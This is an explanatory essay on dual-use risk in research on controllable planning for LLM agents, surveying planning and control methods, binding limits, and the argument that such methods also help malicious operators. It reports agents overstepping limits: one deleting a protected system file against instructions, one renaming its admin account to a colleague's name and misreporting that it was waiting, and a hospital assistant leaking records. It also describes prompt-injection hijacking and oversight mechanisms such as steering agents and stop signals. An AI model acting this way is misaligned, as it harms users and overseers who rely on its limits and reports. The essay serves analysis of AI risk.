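# Dual-use risk in research on controllable planning for LLM agents, and how it is assessed

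## Planning agents, controllability and dual use

An LLM agent uses a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to choose actions and carry them out with software tools over many steps. It may search the web, edit files, run code or send email to reach a goal someone has set. Agents often go wrong on long tasks, so researchers have worked on controllable planning methods, which make an agent lay out a plan, stay within set limits, and revise the plan when a person corrects it. This research is dual-use because people who mean harm also want agents that stay on task, and a method for keeping an agent to its instructions usually works whatever the instructions are.

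Suppose a university group publishes a planner of this kind. An office worker can use it to have an agent book a conference trip for under $2,000, with no overnight flights and no payment until she approves it, and the agent still follows these instructions forty steps later. A reviewer of the paper asks whether the planner would work just as well for a fraudster's agent, which has to keep to a fixed budget and tell the same false story in every message. It probably would, because nothing in the planner distinguishes between the two users. But this is only a small part of assessing the risk, which also depends on how much the fraudster gains over the tools he already has and how many expensive mistakes the planner prevents for everyone else.

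### What an agent consists of

*The Shadow Self* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent is usually built. A language model reasons and plans, a memory stores context, and tools such as search engines and databases connect the model to the world. The scaffold, which some researchers call the "harness", is the software that gives the model its memory and tools, along with any checks on what the model does. The operator is the person or organisation that sets the agent's goal and constraints. In the example, both the office worker and the fraudster are operators.

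Agents are a separate safety topic because they take actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026), a statement with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, identifies this as the important difference from earlier generative AI. An agent may send an email before anyone reads it, whereas a chatbot's bad answer has no effect until a person uses it.

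A plan is the sequence or graph of steps an agent intends to take to reach its goal. Agents that repair software usually work from a plan with four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it, and test the patch. In most systems this plan is just text in the model's instructions. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, point out that such a plan is only advisory. The model chooses each action based on everything in its context, the text it currently has to work with, so the plan may influence its choices less and less as error messages and file contents accumulate.

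### Why long tasks fail

Agents fail more often on long tasks partly because errors compound. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time, and never notices or repairs a mistake, it completes a ten-step task 82% of the time and a fifty-step task only 36% of the time. This model is crude, since real agents sometimes repair mistakes, but the measured drop can be even steeper. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened tasks in controlled increments across web browsing, operating systems, databases and simulated robotics, and found that success fell abruptly past a certain length. They tested GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, which newer models have since overtaken, so the lengths at which these agents failed will soon be out of date, though the kinds of failure they catalogued should stay relevant for longer.

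One kind is the broken constraint. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) gives an example from a dialogue test without tools. A user tells GPT-5.4 never to recommend a product priced above $50, and eight turns later the model recommends headphones at $349. In the paper's tests, lapses of this type, where the model stops applying a numerical condition in a rule after many turns, made up 63% of all failures on logical rules and occurred in five of the seven models. The consequences get worse when the model has tools. Wang, Bai and colleagues describe an agent that was instructed not to change sensitive system files but later wrote and ran a script that deleted one. The instruction was still in the agent's context at the time. They distinguish this from true memory loss, where the conversation outgrows the context and the scaffold drops or summarises the early part.

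Early mistakes do disproportionate damage. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems to the first fault that led to the failure. The median fault came 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record held evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. A language model annotated the runs, so the exact percentages should be treated with some caution, but the overall pattern fits other work. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) found that, in fully predictable environments, agents that chose one step at a time left the correct path early and rarely got back to it, while agents that looked ahead recovered far more consistently.

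Goal drift is an agent's tendency to deviate over time from the goal in its instructions. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) found some drift in every agent tested, and more in long tasks that required adaptation under adversarial pressure. Newer models do better. In the stock-trading simulation of *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), recent agents held to their goal under pressure, but they often continued the drift when they took over a record in which a weaker agent had already drifted.

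### Whose control?

Controllability is the degree to which people can specify an agent's behaviour in advance, correct it while it runs, and stop it. In *Position: AI Safety Requires Effective Controllability*, Li, Feng and Sun (2026) emphasize control while the system is running. They consider a system controllable if it reliably halts, changes direction or accepts a restriction in response to an explicit signal, and works normally without such a signal.

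"People" can mean the operator, the company that provides the model or the public, who may all want different things from the same agent. When the office worker books her trip, this causes no conflict, because she wants the agent to obey her, the provider is happy for it to do so, and the public has no stake. In the fraud case, the fraudster wants the agent to obey, the provider wants it to refuse, and the people receiving the messages cannot instruct it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that who has the authority to interrupt or override a system is a governance problem, but they do not solve it. The term "alignment" has the same gap. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define it as a system's propensity to act in line with human intentions, values or norms, and add that these may be the developer's, the user's, a community's or society's,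 depending on context.

So the one word "controllability" covers two properties that a reader has to keep apart.

**Plan adherence** is how closely an agent's actions match its plan and the constraints its operator set. It is measurable. Liu and colleagues score a software-repair run on coverage (the share of planned phases that occur at all), order (the share that first occur in the right sequence) and fidelity (the number of planned phases divided by the number of distinct phases in the plan and the run together, so that extra phases lower the score). The overall score is the geometric mean:

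compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

Suppose an agent finds the code and patches it without reproducing the bug or testing the patch, and does nothing outside the plan. Its coverage is 2/4, its order is 2/4, and its fidelity is 1, for a score of 0.63. An agent that goes through all four phases but tries to reproduce the bug before looking at the code scores 0.91. Neither the formula nor its inputs take the plan's purpose into account.

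Current agents could improve a lot on measures like this. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had models declare a plan, then checked whether they carried out its steps in order, allowing extra actions in between. On a web-browsing benchmark, DeepSeek-V4 followed its plan in 73% of runs for the shortest plans, 39% for plans of four or five steps, and 6% for plans of more than ten. Departing from a plan isn't always a mistake, since the plan may have been poor. In a study of 21,120 runs, Liu and colleagues found that a bad plan hurt performance more than having no plan.

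A **binding limit** is a restriction that holds even against the operator's wishes. The standard example is a permission boundary set by the model's provider. If the provider's servers block a category of action, the operator can't remove the block by rewriting the instructions.

Oota and colleagues also built scaffolds that fix the order of the work in program code, so the model can't depart from it. Whoever runs such a scaffold can still edit or delete the code. A spending cap that the office worker writes into her own scaffold therefore helps her control the agent but doesn't limit her, however strictly the software enforces it. Anyone can download the learned parameters of an open-weight model, so an operator may run the whole system on his own machines, which leaves the provider almost no way to impose a limit he can't remove. Casper and colleagues warn that people can tamper with such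 models and use them without oversight.

ControlBench, a benchmark built by Li and colleagues, shows how much the two properties can differ. It has 900 high-risk tasks, each with an objective and a restriction that conflicts with it, and the agent fails a task if it pursues the objective despite the restriction. An agent built on GPT-5.2 failed 63% of the time, and still failed 58% or 59% of the time with two kinds of added safeguard. Li and colleagues call these failures of control, which they are for whoever imposed the restriction, but for someone who wanted the objective, the agent did its job. A planner that strengthened pursuit of the objective and did nothing for the restriction could therefore make this score worse, while its developers truthfully reported that their agent followed its plan better. However, the benchmark puts the objective and restriction in the same task description,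 so it doesn't directly test a limit that a provider imposes from outside.

### What counts as dual use

In export law, "dual use" has long had a narrower meaning than in the reviewer's question. The European Union applies the term to goods, software and technology with both civilian and military applications. This distinction works tolerably for machine tools and chemicals but poorly for the planner, because an army scheduling its supply lorries counts as a military use, while the fraudster's use counts as civilian even though it is harmful.

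*Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) defines dual use for research on language technology, drawing on a survey of people in the field. It defines the term as the malicious reuse of technical and research artefacts that their makers developed without harmful intent. The definition depends on both the maker's intent and the intent of someone else who reuses the artefact. The fraudster's agent clearly meets it, but the army's lorries do not unless some further fact shows malice.

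It leaves out two kinds of harm:

- Unintended side effects. Kaffee and colleagues give the example of machine translation that treats men and women differently. The harm is real, but it comes from bias in the data and the model, and nobody reused the system in order to cause it.
- Work whose primary use is already harmful. They put software that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes in this group. One can dispute the example, but the logic is clear enough: if the main purpose does the damage, there is no second use to worry about.

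Under the exclusions, if an office worker's agent follows its plan faithfully but books the wrong hotel, that harm belongs in the planner paper's discussion of limitations or reliability, not dual use.

The definition's treatment of harm is another weakness. Kaffee and colleagues limit it to "violence", which they distinguish from "sanction", harm that those in power regard as justified, such as a government's penalties for breaking a regulation. Yet government surveillance was among the harms their own respondents named most often. Whether a state that uses a planning agent to watch its critics counts as a malicious user may therefore depend on who is judging. The definition also doesn't distinguish degrees of risk. It covers even spreadsheets and email if one criminal uses them, so "this work is dual-use" is almost trivially true of any general-purpose method. To judge whether a method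 is worrying, a reviewer needs an estimate of how much it adds to what malicious users can already do.

### Misuse and accident

Misuse is harm that an operator intends, such as when a fraudster sets an agent to deceive people. Ordinary AI tools are already misused in similar ways. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes that fraudsters and scammers increasingly use deepfakes. In cases like these, the agent may be working perfectly. Errors such as forgetting the false story halfway through or writing to the same person twice would hinder the fraud and benefit the victims.

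An accident is harm that no operator intended, caused by an agent's error or by its pursuit of something it was not asked to do. Wang, Wen and colleagues retell one from a simulated software company. The agent's task was to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was, then copy the code and start a server. The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It sent the question to a different colleague, then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied and the account still under the wrong name. No one intended this outcome, and the task did not authorise the renaming.

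Accidents in this sense include two things that Chen and colleagues keep separate. They use "malfunction" for cases where the model isn't capable enough or part of the system breaks, and "misalignment" for cases where everything works and the request is innocent, but the agent still does something harmful. Their example of misalignment is a hospital assistant that, with more patients on the way, sends patient records to an outside service because that would be faster. Hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page that someone else's agent reads and follows, is harder to classify. The attacker intends the harm but the operator doesn't, so it counts as an accident under the definitions here, and the operator would want an agent that kept to the original plan.

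People who worry about publishing planners are mostly concerned about misuse, while those who defend it mostly want to prevent accidents. Both can be right about the same planner, because keeping an agent from forgetting a condition helps it carry out a fraud as readily as it helps it book travel.

Steadier agents can also make accidents worse. *Inherited Goal Drift* raises the concern that agents' inability to stick to a goal over long contexts currently limits the risk from deceptive or manipulative agents. An agent with the wrong goal does less damage if it loses track of that goal. Casper and colleagues report that incidents of misuse and malfunction are both growing, which doesn't help decide how much weight to give each.

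## How planning methods give an operator more control

Suppose the office worker has a second conference, in a city she can reach by train. She gives her agent $900 for transport and a hotel, and tells it not to book a flight. The agent finds a return flight for $240, a return train for $310, and two hotels, the Plain at $480 for the stay and the Grand at $700. Only the train and the Plain, at $790 together, meet both of her conditions. A language model could probably work this out from a written request, but a real trip may have hundreds of options and dozens of steps, and agents tend to lose track of conditions like these. Researchers have tried to enforce such conditions at various points, from the search for a plan to payment.

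### Classical planning

Classical planning is decades older than language models. A person describes the world as a set of facts and lists the actions that can change them. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which hold afterwards. The trip needs two actions:

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Book transport *t* | She has no ticket; *t* is not a flight; *t* costs no more than the money left | She has a ticket; the money left falls by the price of *t* |
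| Book hotel *h* | She has a ticket; she has no room; *h* costs no more than the money left | She has a room; the money left falls by the price of *h* |

Booking the hotel comes second because the ticket fixes the dates. The planner also needs a starting state (no ticket, no room, $900) and a goal (a ticket and a room). It finds every action whose preconditions hold in the starting state, works out the state each would lead to, and continues from there until it reaches the goal. It then outputs the sequence of actions that led there.

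There are eight ways to book one means of transport and one hotel, counting the order of booking. Four start with the hotel and fail at the first step because she has no ticket. Two start with the flight, which the no-fly precondition excludes. If the agent books the train first, it has $590 left and can't afford the Grand, so the only plan that passes is the train followed by the Plain. Without the no-fly precondition, the flight followed by the Plain would also pass, at $720, and a planner that minimised cost would choose it.

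If the description is correct, every plan the planner returns satisfies the constraints, and an exhaustive search of a finite problem will find a valid plan if one exists. A language model that only reads its instructions guarantees neither. The search can become enormous, though. Twenty options at each of ten steps give about ten trillion sequences, so practical planners use heuristics, rough estimates of how far a state is from the goal, to choose where to search first. Writing the description and keeping it up to date is often the bigger problem. If the Plain adds a $120 cleaning fee and nobody enters it, the planner will return a "valid" plan that is $10 over budget.

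A language model can translate an ordinary request into a formal planning language such as PDDL and pass the result to a solver. In *CARL*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object that such systems depend on outside tools and on engineering for each new task. They also tested what models can do without a solver. On BlocksWorld, a set of block-stacking puzzles with every rule in the prompt, GPT-4o solved 42.4% and DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, solved 98.2%. On TravelPlanner, where the model must pick out the constraints in a traveller's request and choose transport, hotels and meals to fit, R1 produced a fully valid plan only 12.2% of the time. Both models are old by now, but the gap between R1's two scores suggests that a model's success at stacking blocks is a poor guide to how well it can plan a trip.

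### Searching only among permitted actions

Alrashedy, Srihari and colleagues (2025), in *Constraints-of-Thought*, divide the work differently: a language model writes the constraints and a search program enforces them. The user describes a strategy in ordinary words, and the model turns it into a series of pairs

c_t = ⟨i_t, κ_t⟩

where i_t is an intent in plain language and κ_t is a constraint that software can check. For any action a, κ_t(a) is 1 if the action satisfies the constraint and 0 if it doesn't. If A(s) is the set of actions available in state s, the constraint shrinks it to

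A_κ(s) = {a ∈ A(s) : κ(a) = 1}

For the trip, one intent might be "get there without flying", with a κ that assigns 0 to any flight. This reduces the transport options from A(s) = {flight, train} to A_κ(s) = {train}. After the agent has chosen the train, a budget constraint similarly removes every hotel except the Plain.

The search program is a version of Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possible plans. In each round it follows a promising branch to its end, adds new actions there, scores the result, and passes the score back up the branch. To decide which branch to follow from a point v in the tree, it picks the action with the highest value of

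Q(v, a) + c·√( ln(1 + N(v)) / (1 + N(v, a)) ) + λ·log P(a | s, κ)

Q measures how well plans have scored so far after action a. N counts visits, so the middle term favours actions the program has rarely tried. P is the probability the language model gives the action, and c and λ weight the second and third terms. At the end of the branch, the model proposes new actions, and κ removes the bad ones before they enter the tree.

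In the algorithm as Alrashedy and colleagues write it, each round of search enforces only one of the operator's constraints, and there are as many rounds as constraints. A round guided by the budget could therefore add the $240 flight. A final check compares the finished plan with all the constraints and deletes whatever breaks them, but it doesn't search for a replacement, so the office worker's plan could end up with a hotel room but no flight. Alrashedy and colleagues prefer this to presenting an invalid plan as valid, and leave the repair to a person or to other software.

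The main test used the opening of the board game Risk, with 1,053 written strategies and their matching troop placements. The score measured how far troops would have to move to turn the program's placement into the reference placement, so lower is better. With GPT-5.2, the full method scored 0.54, compared with 0.58 for simply asking the model and 0.79 for tree search without the constraints. The full method came first with all six models tested, although with one the margin was only 0.01. Writing out the pairs without using them in a search was no better than asking directly with any of the models, so the benefit seems to come from letting the constraints decide which actions the program considers.

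The timing of the check also matters. On 100 of the Risk examples, removing bad actions during the search instead of afterwards improved the score from 0.86 to 0.75 (lower is better) and cut the time per example from 13.6 to 9.8 seconds, because the program no longer extended plans that had already failed. A rival method that translated each strategy into a formal optimisation problem did worse than asking the model directly in all six cases. Risk strategies are hard to translate formally because they are vague, as travellers' wishes often are too.

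Gains elsewhere were smaller. With GPT-4.1, the share of computer-aided design scripts that ran successfully rose from 94.5% under ordinary tree search to 95.5%, and accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 95.0% to 96.2%. In both areas a language model did the checking, so the constraint was only as reliable as that model's judgement, whereas in Risk ordinary program code checked the final plan.

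The method also depends on the model writing the right constraint. If the office worker says she would "rather not fly", the model might record an absolute ban, or nothing at all. An overly strict constraint can rule out every good plan. To test the effect of such mistakes, Alrashedy and colleagues deliberately corrupted the troop numbers in up to 30% of the constraints, and the results got gradually worse without collapsing. This suggests the method can tolerate some wrong troop numbers, but a missing no-fly constraint would be a different kind of error, because nothing would stop the search from choosing a flight.

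### Training a model to attend to constraints

Instead of adding a checker, Qi and colleagues change the model. They use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Their reward for a plan y in answer to a request x has two parts:

R(x, y) = R_task(x, y) + α·R_CA(x, y)

R_task is 1 if the plan is valid and 0 otherwise. To calculate R_CA, the training program removes the constraints from the request, giving x∖C, and compares the model's behaviour with and without them:

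R_CA(x, y) = D_KL[ π(y | x) ‖ π(y | x∖C) ]

Here π is the probability the model gives to a plan, and D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, with zero meaning they are identical. The office worker's full request includes her conditions of $900 and no flights, while the reduced one just asks for a trip to the conference. A model that plans the same trip in both cases has ignored her conditions and gets no bonus.

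Suppose the model chooses the train 20% of the time when the request says nothing about flying, and 90% of the time when the request rules flights out. For that choice alone, the divergence is 0.9·ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1·ln(0.1/0.8), or about 1.15. But if mentioning flights, even to rule them out, makes a badly trained model choose them 98% of the time instead of 80%, the divergence is still positive, at about 0.15. The bonus therefore rewards the model for reacting to a constraint even in the wrong direction, and the model has to learn the correct reaction from R_task. Qi and colleagues set α to 0.001, which keeps the bonus's influence small.

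Even a small bonus can help when every attempt fails. If a weak model produces eight invalid plans, R_task is 0 for all of them, but the bonus still differs, so training can favor some plans over others. In the paper's tests, the smallest model trained, with 1.7 billion parameters, learned nothing on BlocksWorld from the ordinary reward but made progress with the bonus.

Qi and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on 45 TravelPlanner requests and tested it on 180 others. The untrained model satisfied every constraint in 2.2% of its plans. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised this to 45.0%, and adding the bonus raised it to 56.1%. About four-fifths of the improvement therefore came from ordinary training, and the bonus accounted for roughly 20 extra valid plans out of 180. On BlocksWorld, the bonus added 3.4 points. When they removed the goal instead of the constraints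 from the comparison request, the result fell below that of ordinary training, which supports their view that attention to constraints in particular helps.

The trained model still broke at least one constraint in 44% of its travel plans. Training makes the model less likely to book the flight, but nothing in the system prevents it from doing so. The method also requires access to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so a customer who can only send requests to a company's model can't use it. But the method needs no solver or extra checks at the time of booking, and the operator can combine it with any of the other methods.

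### Enforcing the plan while the agent runs

Two groups have moved the plan out of the model's instructions and into software that determines what happens next, which makes the model less able to deviate from the plan.

Srivastava, Khojastepour and colleagues (2026), in *RunAgent*, start from a plan in ordinary language with a few reserved words. IF makes a step conditional, GOTO jumps to another step, and FORALL repeats a step for every item in a list, which language models otherwise tend to do for only some of the items. The inputs are a general task, the details of the case and the plan. Before starting, a model lists the constraints, one condition at a time. For each step, the system then:

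1. chooses whether to use a tool, write and run a short program, or ask the model directly;
2. carries out the step and checks that the output makes sense;
3. picks the constraints that matter for this step, has one model call explain whether the output breaks each of them, and has another call decide on the basis of that explanation;
4. saves the output if it passes, or retries with a note on what went wrong.

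If the transport step returns the $240 flight, the check should catch it, and the next attempt will include the reason for the rejection. Once the limited retries run out, RunAgent prompts the model for an answer, accepts it without further checks, and moves on. A step usually runs out of retries because the constraint is hard to satisfy, for instance when the trains are full, so the office worker's no-fly condition could lapse when she most needs it. It would be safer for a booking agent to stop and ask her, and an engineer could make that change without altering the rest of the system.

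On a calendar-scheduling test, RunAgent, which runs on GPT-4o, scored 81.1%, or 75.4% without its constraint checks. GPT-4o alone scored 58.3%, and only 46.9% when given a plan as text, so providing a plan without enforcing it made the results worse. On trip planning, RunAgent scored 14.7%, compared with 3.1% for GPT-4o and 41.6% for PlanGEN, an earlier planning system that ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Gemini alone scored 34.8%, so the underlying model probably explains most of the gap between RunAgent and PlanGEN. Still, the abstract's claim that RunAgent outperforms PlanGEN holds for calendar scheduling but not for trip planning.

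Oota and colleagues built their scaffolds for holding agents to declared plans in four versions, called executors, each of which fixes a different way of working:

- The predefined executor writes a complete plan and follows it without changes.
- The sequential executor revises the rest of the plan after each step.
- The hierarchical executor divides the task into parts and gives them to separate workers.
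- The search executor tries several complete plans and has a judge pick the best result.

For the conference trip, the hierarchical version might assign the train to one worker and the hotel to another, and both would need access to the amount left from the $900.

In ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores, an agent using DeepSeek-V4 succeeded 48.0% of the time with its plan as text and 91.8% with the search executor. The 91.8% is for the best of four executors, which the researchers could identify only after running all of them. When the model chose its own executor for each task, it reached 72.1%. The search executor also gets several attempts. Giving an ordinary agent three attempts and the same judge narrowed the difference but didn't remove it.

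The other results were more modest. On software repair, success rose from 36.0% to 44.2% with the best executor and to 41.5% when the model chose its own. On WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, DeepSeek-V4 did slightly worse when it chose its own executor than with a plan as text. Across the benchmarks, the models' choices were no better than picking executors at random in the same proportions.

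Fixing the order of steps doesn't ensure that the agent finishes them. In ALFWorld, the hierarchical agents completed every part of their plan in only 30% to 41% of tasks before running out of steps. Adherence is also hard to measure. When two people judged whether 100 runs had kept to their plans, their agreement was only moderately better than chance (a kappa of 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement between the automatic checker and each person was about the same, so small differences between adherence scores probably don't mean much.

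### A second model that redirects the agent

Suppose the rail website keeps timing out, and the office worker's agent starts comparing flights "to get an idea of prices". Each search looks sensible, but after ten of them the agent is no longer working on the trip she asked for. In *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026) use a second model, a steering agent, to detect and correct this sort of drift.

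The steering agent receives the goal and a record of the run so far. Each time the record changes, it makes a quick judgement, in a single pass through the model, about whether to intervene. It compares the probabilities the model gives to answering "yes" and "no":

v = p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no))

The operator sets a threshold τ, and the chance of intervention depends on how v compares with it. If v is 0.8, a threshold of 0.5 gives an 80% chance of intervention, while a threshold of 0.9 reduces it to about 31%. The steering agent reasons at length only when this quick check triggers. It then writes an intervention, such as a reminder that flights are excluded and the rail search is unfinished, and the first agent continues from there.

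Shen and colleagues train the steering agent by going back to points in the middle of earlier runs. At each point, the steering agent tries several interventions, and the first agent finishes the task several times after each one and several times without any. The quick check learns to treat a point as important if the outcomes differ a lot, whether the interventions helped or hurt. The slower part learns to prefer interventions that work better than leaving the first agent alone. The first agent doesn't change during training.

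On seven question-answering tests, the trained steering agent raised the average F1 score, which measures the overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one, from 42.7 to 49.4 out of 100. It intervened slightly less than once per task. An untrained steering agent raised the score by 1.8 points. Intervening as often as possible raised it by 17.1 points but required many more calls to the second model. The trained steering agent also raised the scores of three other models it had never supervised, by 5.9 to 15.8 points.

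The second model was newer and stronger than the one it supervised, so some of the gain could come from help with the questions rather than from correcting drift. Shen and colleagues partly control for this by training the same strong model either to plan in advance or to check the answer at the end. Those gains were only about 3 and 2 points, respectively, so supervision during the run does seem to matter.

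A poor steering agent can make a system perform worse, though. In a system of five agents, an untrained steering agent that intervened at every handover lowered the average score by 7.1 points and increased the number of turns per task from 9.2 to 24.1. After training, the same arrangement gained 5.3 points, although scores fell on some of the simpler questions. All of these tests involved searching for information, where a mistake wastes time. Shen and colleagues didn't test actions such as paying for a ticket, where a reminder that arrives one step late is useless.

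### Who sets the goal and the constraints

These planning methods take the goal as an input, so an operator can change it without changing the algorithm. In classical planning, the operator enters the goal as a list of facts. She could replace "a ticket and a room" with "a delivered parcel", supply the relevant actions, and run the same search. In constraint-guided search, the user writes the strategy and the model derives κ from it. RunAgent takes the task from the operator. A model then adds constraints, but the model is prompted to add only conditions that the request states or implies. The steering agent also receives its goal as an input.

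A model trained to stay within hotel budgets may not stay within the limits of a very different task, and a steering agent trained only on search problems may misjudge other work. An operator with a new goal might therefore have to retrain the model or agent on new examples, though the reward would keep the same form, since it compares the model's behaviour with and without whatever constraints the request contains.

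In an experiment by Alrashedy and colleagues, eighteen people described strategies for the board game Risk. The system sometimes followed a person's strategy, sometimes played only to win, and sometimes deliberately worked against what the person wanted. Participants gave the version that followed their strategy better ratings for trust and alignment, but the researchers chose which version they got. The person typing instructions may not be the one controlling the system, and these methods serve whoever configures it.

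Researchers describe methods like these as purpose-agnostic, and similar planners already exist for penetration testing, which means attacking a computer system with permission to find its weaknesses. Oota and colleagues acknowledge in their ethics statement that better planning could also serve higher-risk kinds of web automation and software modification. A planner may run on a language model that refuses some requests, but the refusal comes from the model, not the planning method. A classical planner contains no language model, so it can't refuse anything.

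### Limits that hold against the operator

A permission gate is software between an agent and its tools that allows each action, refuses it or asks for approval. Suppose the office worker's employer sets her company card to decline airline payments and to stop working once the trip has cost $900. Her agent can still plan a flight, but it can't pay for one with that card. The limit binds her as well as the agent because her employer controls the card. The same rules on her own card would restrain only the agent, since she could change them.

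A gate can only use the information that reaches it. The card company sees only the merchant and the amount, so it can't tell whether the agent is buying a train or plane ticket from a travel website that sells both. A gate inside the booking tool could check the type of ticket, but somebody would have to build one for each tool. Gates also block some harmless actions, such as a payment to an airport hotel that the card company has classified as an airline.

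A stop signal ends or pauses the run. It works well if ordinary program code checks for the signal before every action, and less well if it is just a message that the model has to follow. Here too, a stop button on the office worker's laptop gives her control, while a model provider that can cut off the agent's access can limit what she does with it. Stopping can also leave a task half finished. If the signal arrives between the two bookings, she has a train ticket but no place to stay.

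A provider could also run a steering agent with the provider's own rules as its goal and let it reject the output of the agent it steers. The steering agent would then enforce those rules, but only as reliably as its model recognises violations. Shen and colleagues built their steering agent to help another agent succeed at the user's task, so its results there are little evidence of how well it would block a task that breaks a provider's rules.

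Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose a more general limit. They want to measure and cap an agent's agency, which they treat as separate from its intelligence and divide into three dimensions:

- Preference rigidity is how consistently the agent keeps to the same preferences from one task to the next.
- Independent operation is how far it proceeds without asking a person.
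- Goal persistence is how long it keeps pursuing a goal in the face of obstacles.

An office worker's agent with high persistence would try one rail website after another. With low persistence, it might report after the second failure that it couldn't find a train.

To control these dimensions, Boddy and Joseph suggest "agency sliders" that act on the model's internal activity. Researchers would first train simple detectors, called linear probes, to recognise each dimension in the numbers that pass through the model's layers. While the model runs, the system would then adjust those numbers:

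h ← h + α·v

Here h is the activity at a chosen layer, v is the direction associated with a trait such as persistence, and α is the strength of the adjustment. A second probe would measure the result and raise or lower α until the model reached the chosen setting. The idea builds on earlier work that used such probes to measure and change a chatbot's internal representation of its user's age, gender and education. Regulators could require tests at standard settings, allow less agency in sensitive fields, or prohibit systems above a set limit. Insurers could charge more for agents with higher readings.

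Boddy and Joseph haven't tested any of this, and say it needs empirical validation. Persistence may not correspond to a single direction inside a model, and turning it down might damage other abilities. Part of an agent's persistence also comes from its scaffold. RunAgent, for example, retries using a loop in ordinary code, which would keep running however low the model's persistence was set. A regulator would therefore have to test the whole agent. Adjusting the sliders also requires access to the model's internals, so a provider could keep their settings fixed only on models it hosts.

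A lower ceiling on goal persistence is also the only proposal here that works directly against the planning methods. It would restrain an agent with a bad goal, but it would also make the office worker's agent give up on her train sooner. Boddy and Joseph recognise this trade-off and suggest that an agent in critical infrastructure might keep high persistence for reliability but have little independence.

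The table compares what a user needs to apply each method, what resources it uses, and which kind of control it strengthens.

| Method | Access needed | Main costs | What it strengthens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical planning | No access to a language model; a formal description of the task | Writing the description and keeping it current; long searches on large problems | Plan adherence |
| Constraint-guided search (Alrashedy and colleagues) | A model's proposed actions and their probabilities; a checker for each type of task | Repeated model calls; about 10 seconds per example in one Risk test | Plan adherence |
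| Reward for attending to constraints (Qi and colleagues) | The model's weights | Training, on eight data-centre processors in the published tests; little extra cost in use | Plan adherence |
| Enforced execution (Srivastava and colleagues; Oota and colleagues) | Control of the scaffold; ordinary access to a model | Extra calls for checks and retries; several full attempts with the search executor | Plan adherence; also binding limits if someone other than the operator controls the scaffold |
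| Steering agent (Shen and colleagues) | The goal and a live record of the run; the second model's weights, for training | A quick check at every update, occasional longer reasoning, and training | Plan adherence; possibly binding limits if a provider runs it, which Shen and colleagues did not test |
| Permission gate | Control of the tools, accounts or payment system | Delays, and refusals of harmless actions | Both, depending on who controls it |
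| Stop signal | Control of the running software or of access to the model | Half-finished work | Binding limits if the provider holds it; otherwise the operator's power to interrupt, with no effect on plan adherence |
| Cap on agency (Boddy and Joseph) | The model's internal activity while it runs | Unknown; probably less persistence on legitimate tasks | Binding limits, if the provider or a regulator controls the setting; may weaken plan adherence |

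## The argument that better control also helps malicious operators

The argument that publishing better planning methods is risky has four premises:

1. The methods are purpose-agnostic: they work the same way whatever goal the operator sets.
2. Harmful tasks with many steps fail for the same reasons as harmless ones.
3. Agents' unreliability therefore gives potential victims some protection.
4. Published methods reach everyone, including malicious operators.

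If all four premises are true, publishing a better planner removes some of the protection. The argument does not establish how much, and every premise needs some qualification.

### Steering towards opposite ends

The first premise holds for the algorithms themselves. Some alignment researchers use the term "control symmetry" for the degree to which a method that steers an AI system towards one goal can also steer it towards the opposite goal. In work led by the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, researchers adjusted a model's internal activity so that it behaved less immorally and sought less power in a set of text-based games. Adjusting it the other way had the opposite effect. Planners are similarly symmetric. For example, the constraint "never contradict what you told this customer earlier" is useful to both an honest salesman and a fraudster.

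Factual accuracy might be an exception. A tool that checks an agent's claims against documents should help honest users more than malicious ones, because false claims are more likely to conflict with each other and with what the agent looks up, although a fraudster can supply his own documents. Sceptics expect control techniques to favour honest users only slightly at best, because a technique that can instil one set of values can usually instil another if someone changes the training examples.

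The best reply to the premise is that a fraudster's agent may include a model aligned with someone else. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) uses "principal" for the actor an AI system is aligned with. If the principal wants to misuse the system, better alignment makes things worse, and the paper calls this the "bad principal problem". The problem does not arise if the principal is a developer who opposes the misuse, because a model that follows its developer more closely will refuse the fraudster more often.

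OpenAI trained GPT-4 in two rounds, first to be helpful and then to be harmless. A tester who used the model between the two rounds reported that it tried to satisfy any request, however terrible, and that it suggested assassinating named people when he posed as an opponent of AI. Planning methods mostly resemble the first round, since they don't add refusals.

### A censor's toolkit

Ball and Hackemann (2026) make the argument about purpose-agnostic methods at greatest length in their position paper, *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, which ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted for oral presentation. They argue that nothing in alignment methods guarantees a good outcome, so whoever chooses the "intentions and values" decides whether the result protects people or oppresses them. A government can have a model trained to withhold historical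 facts in the same way that a company trains one to withhold bomb-making instructions.

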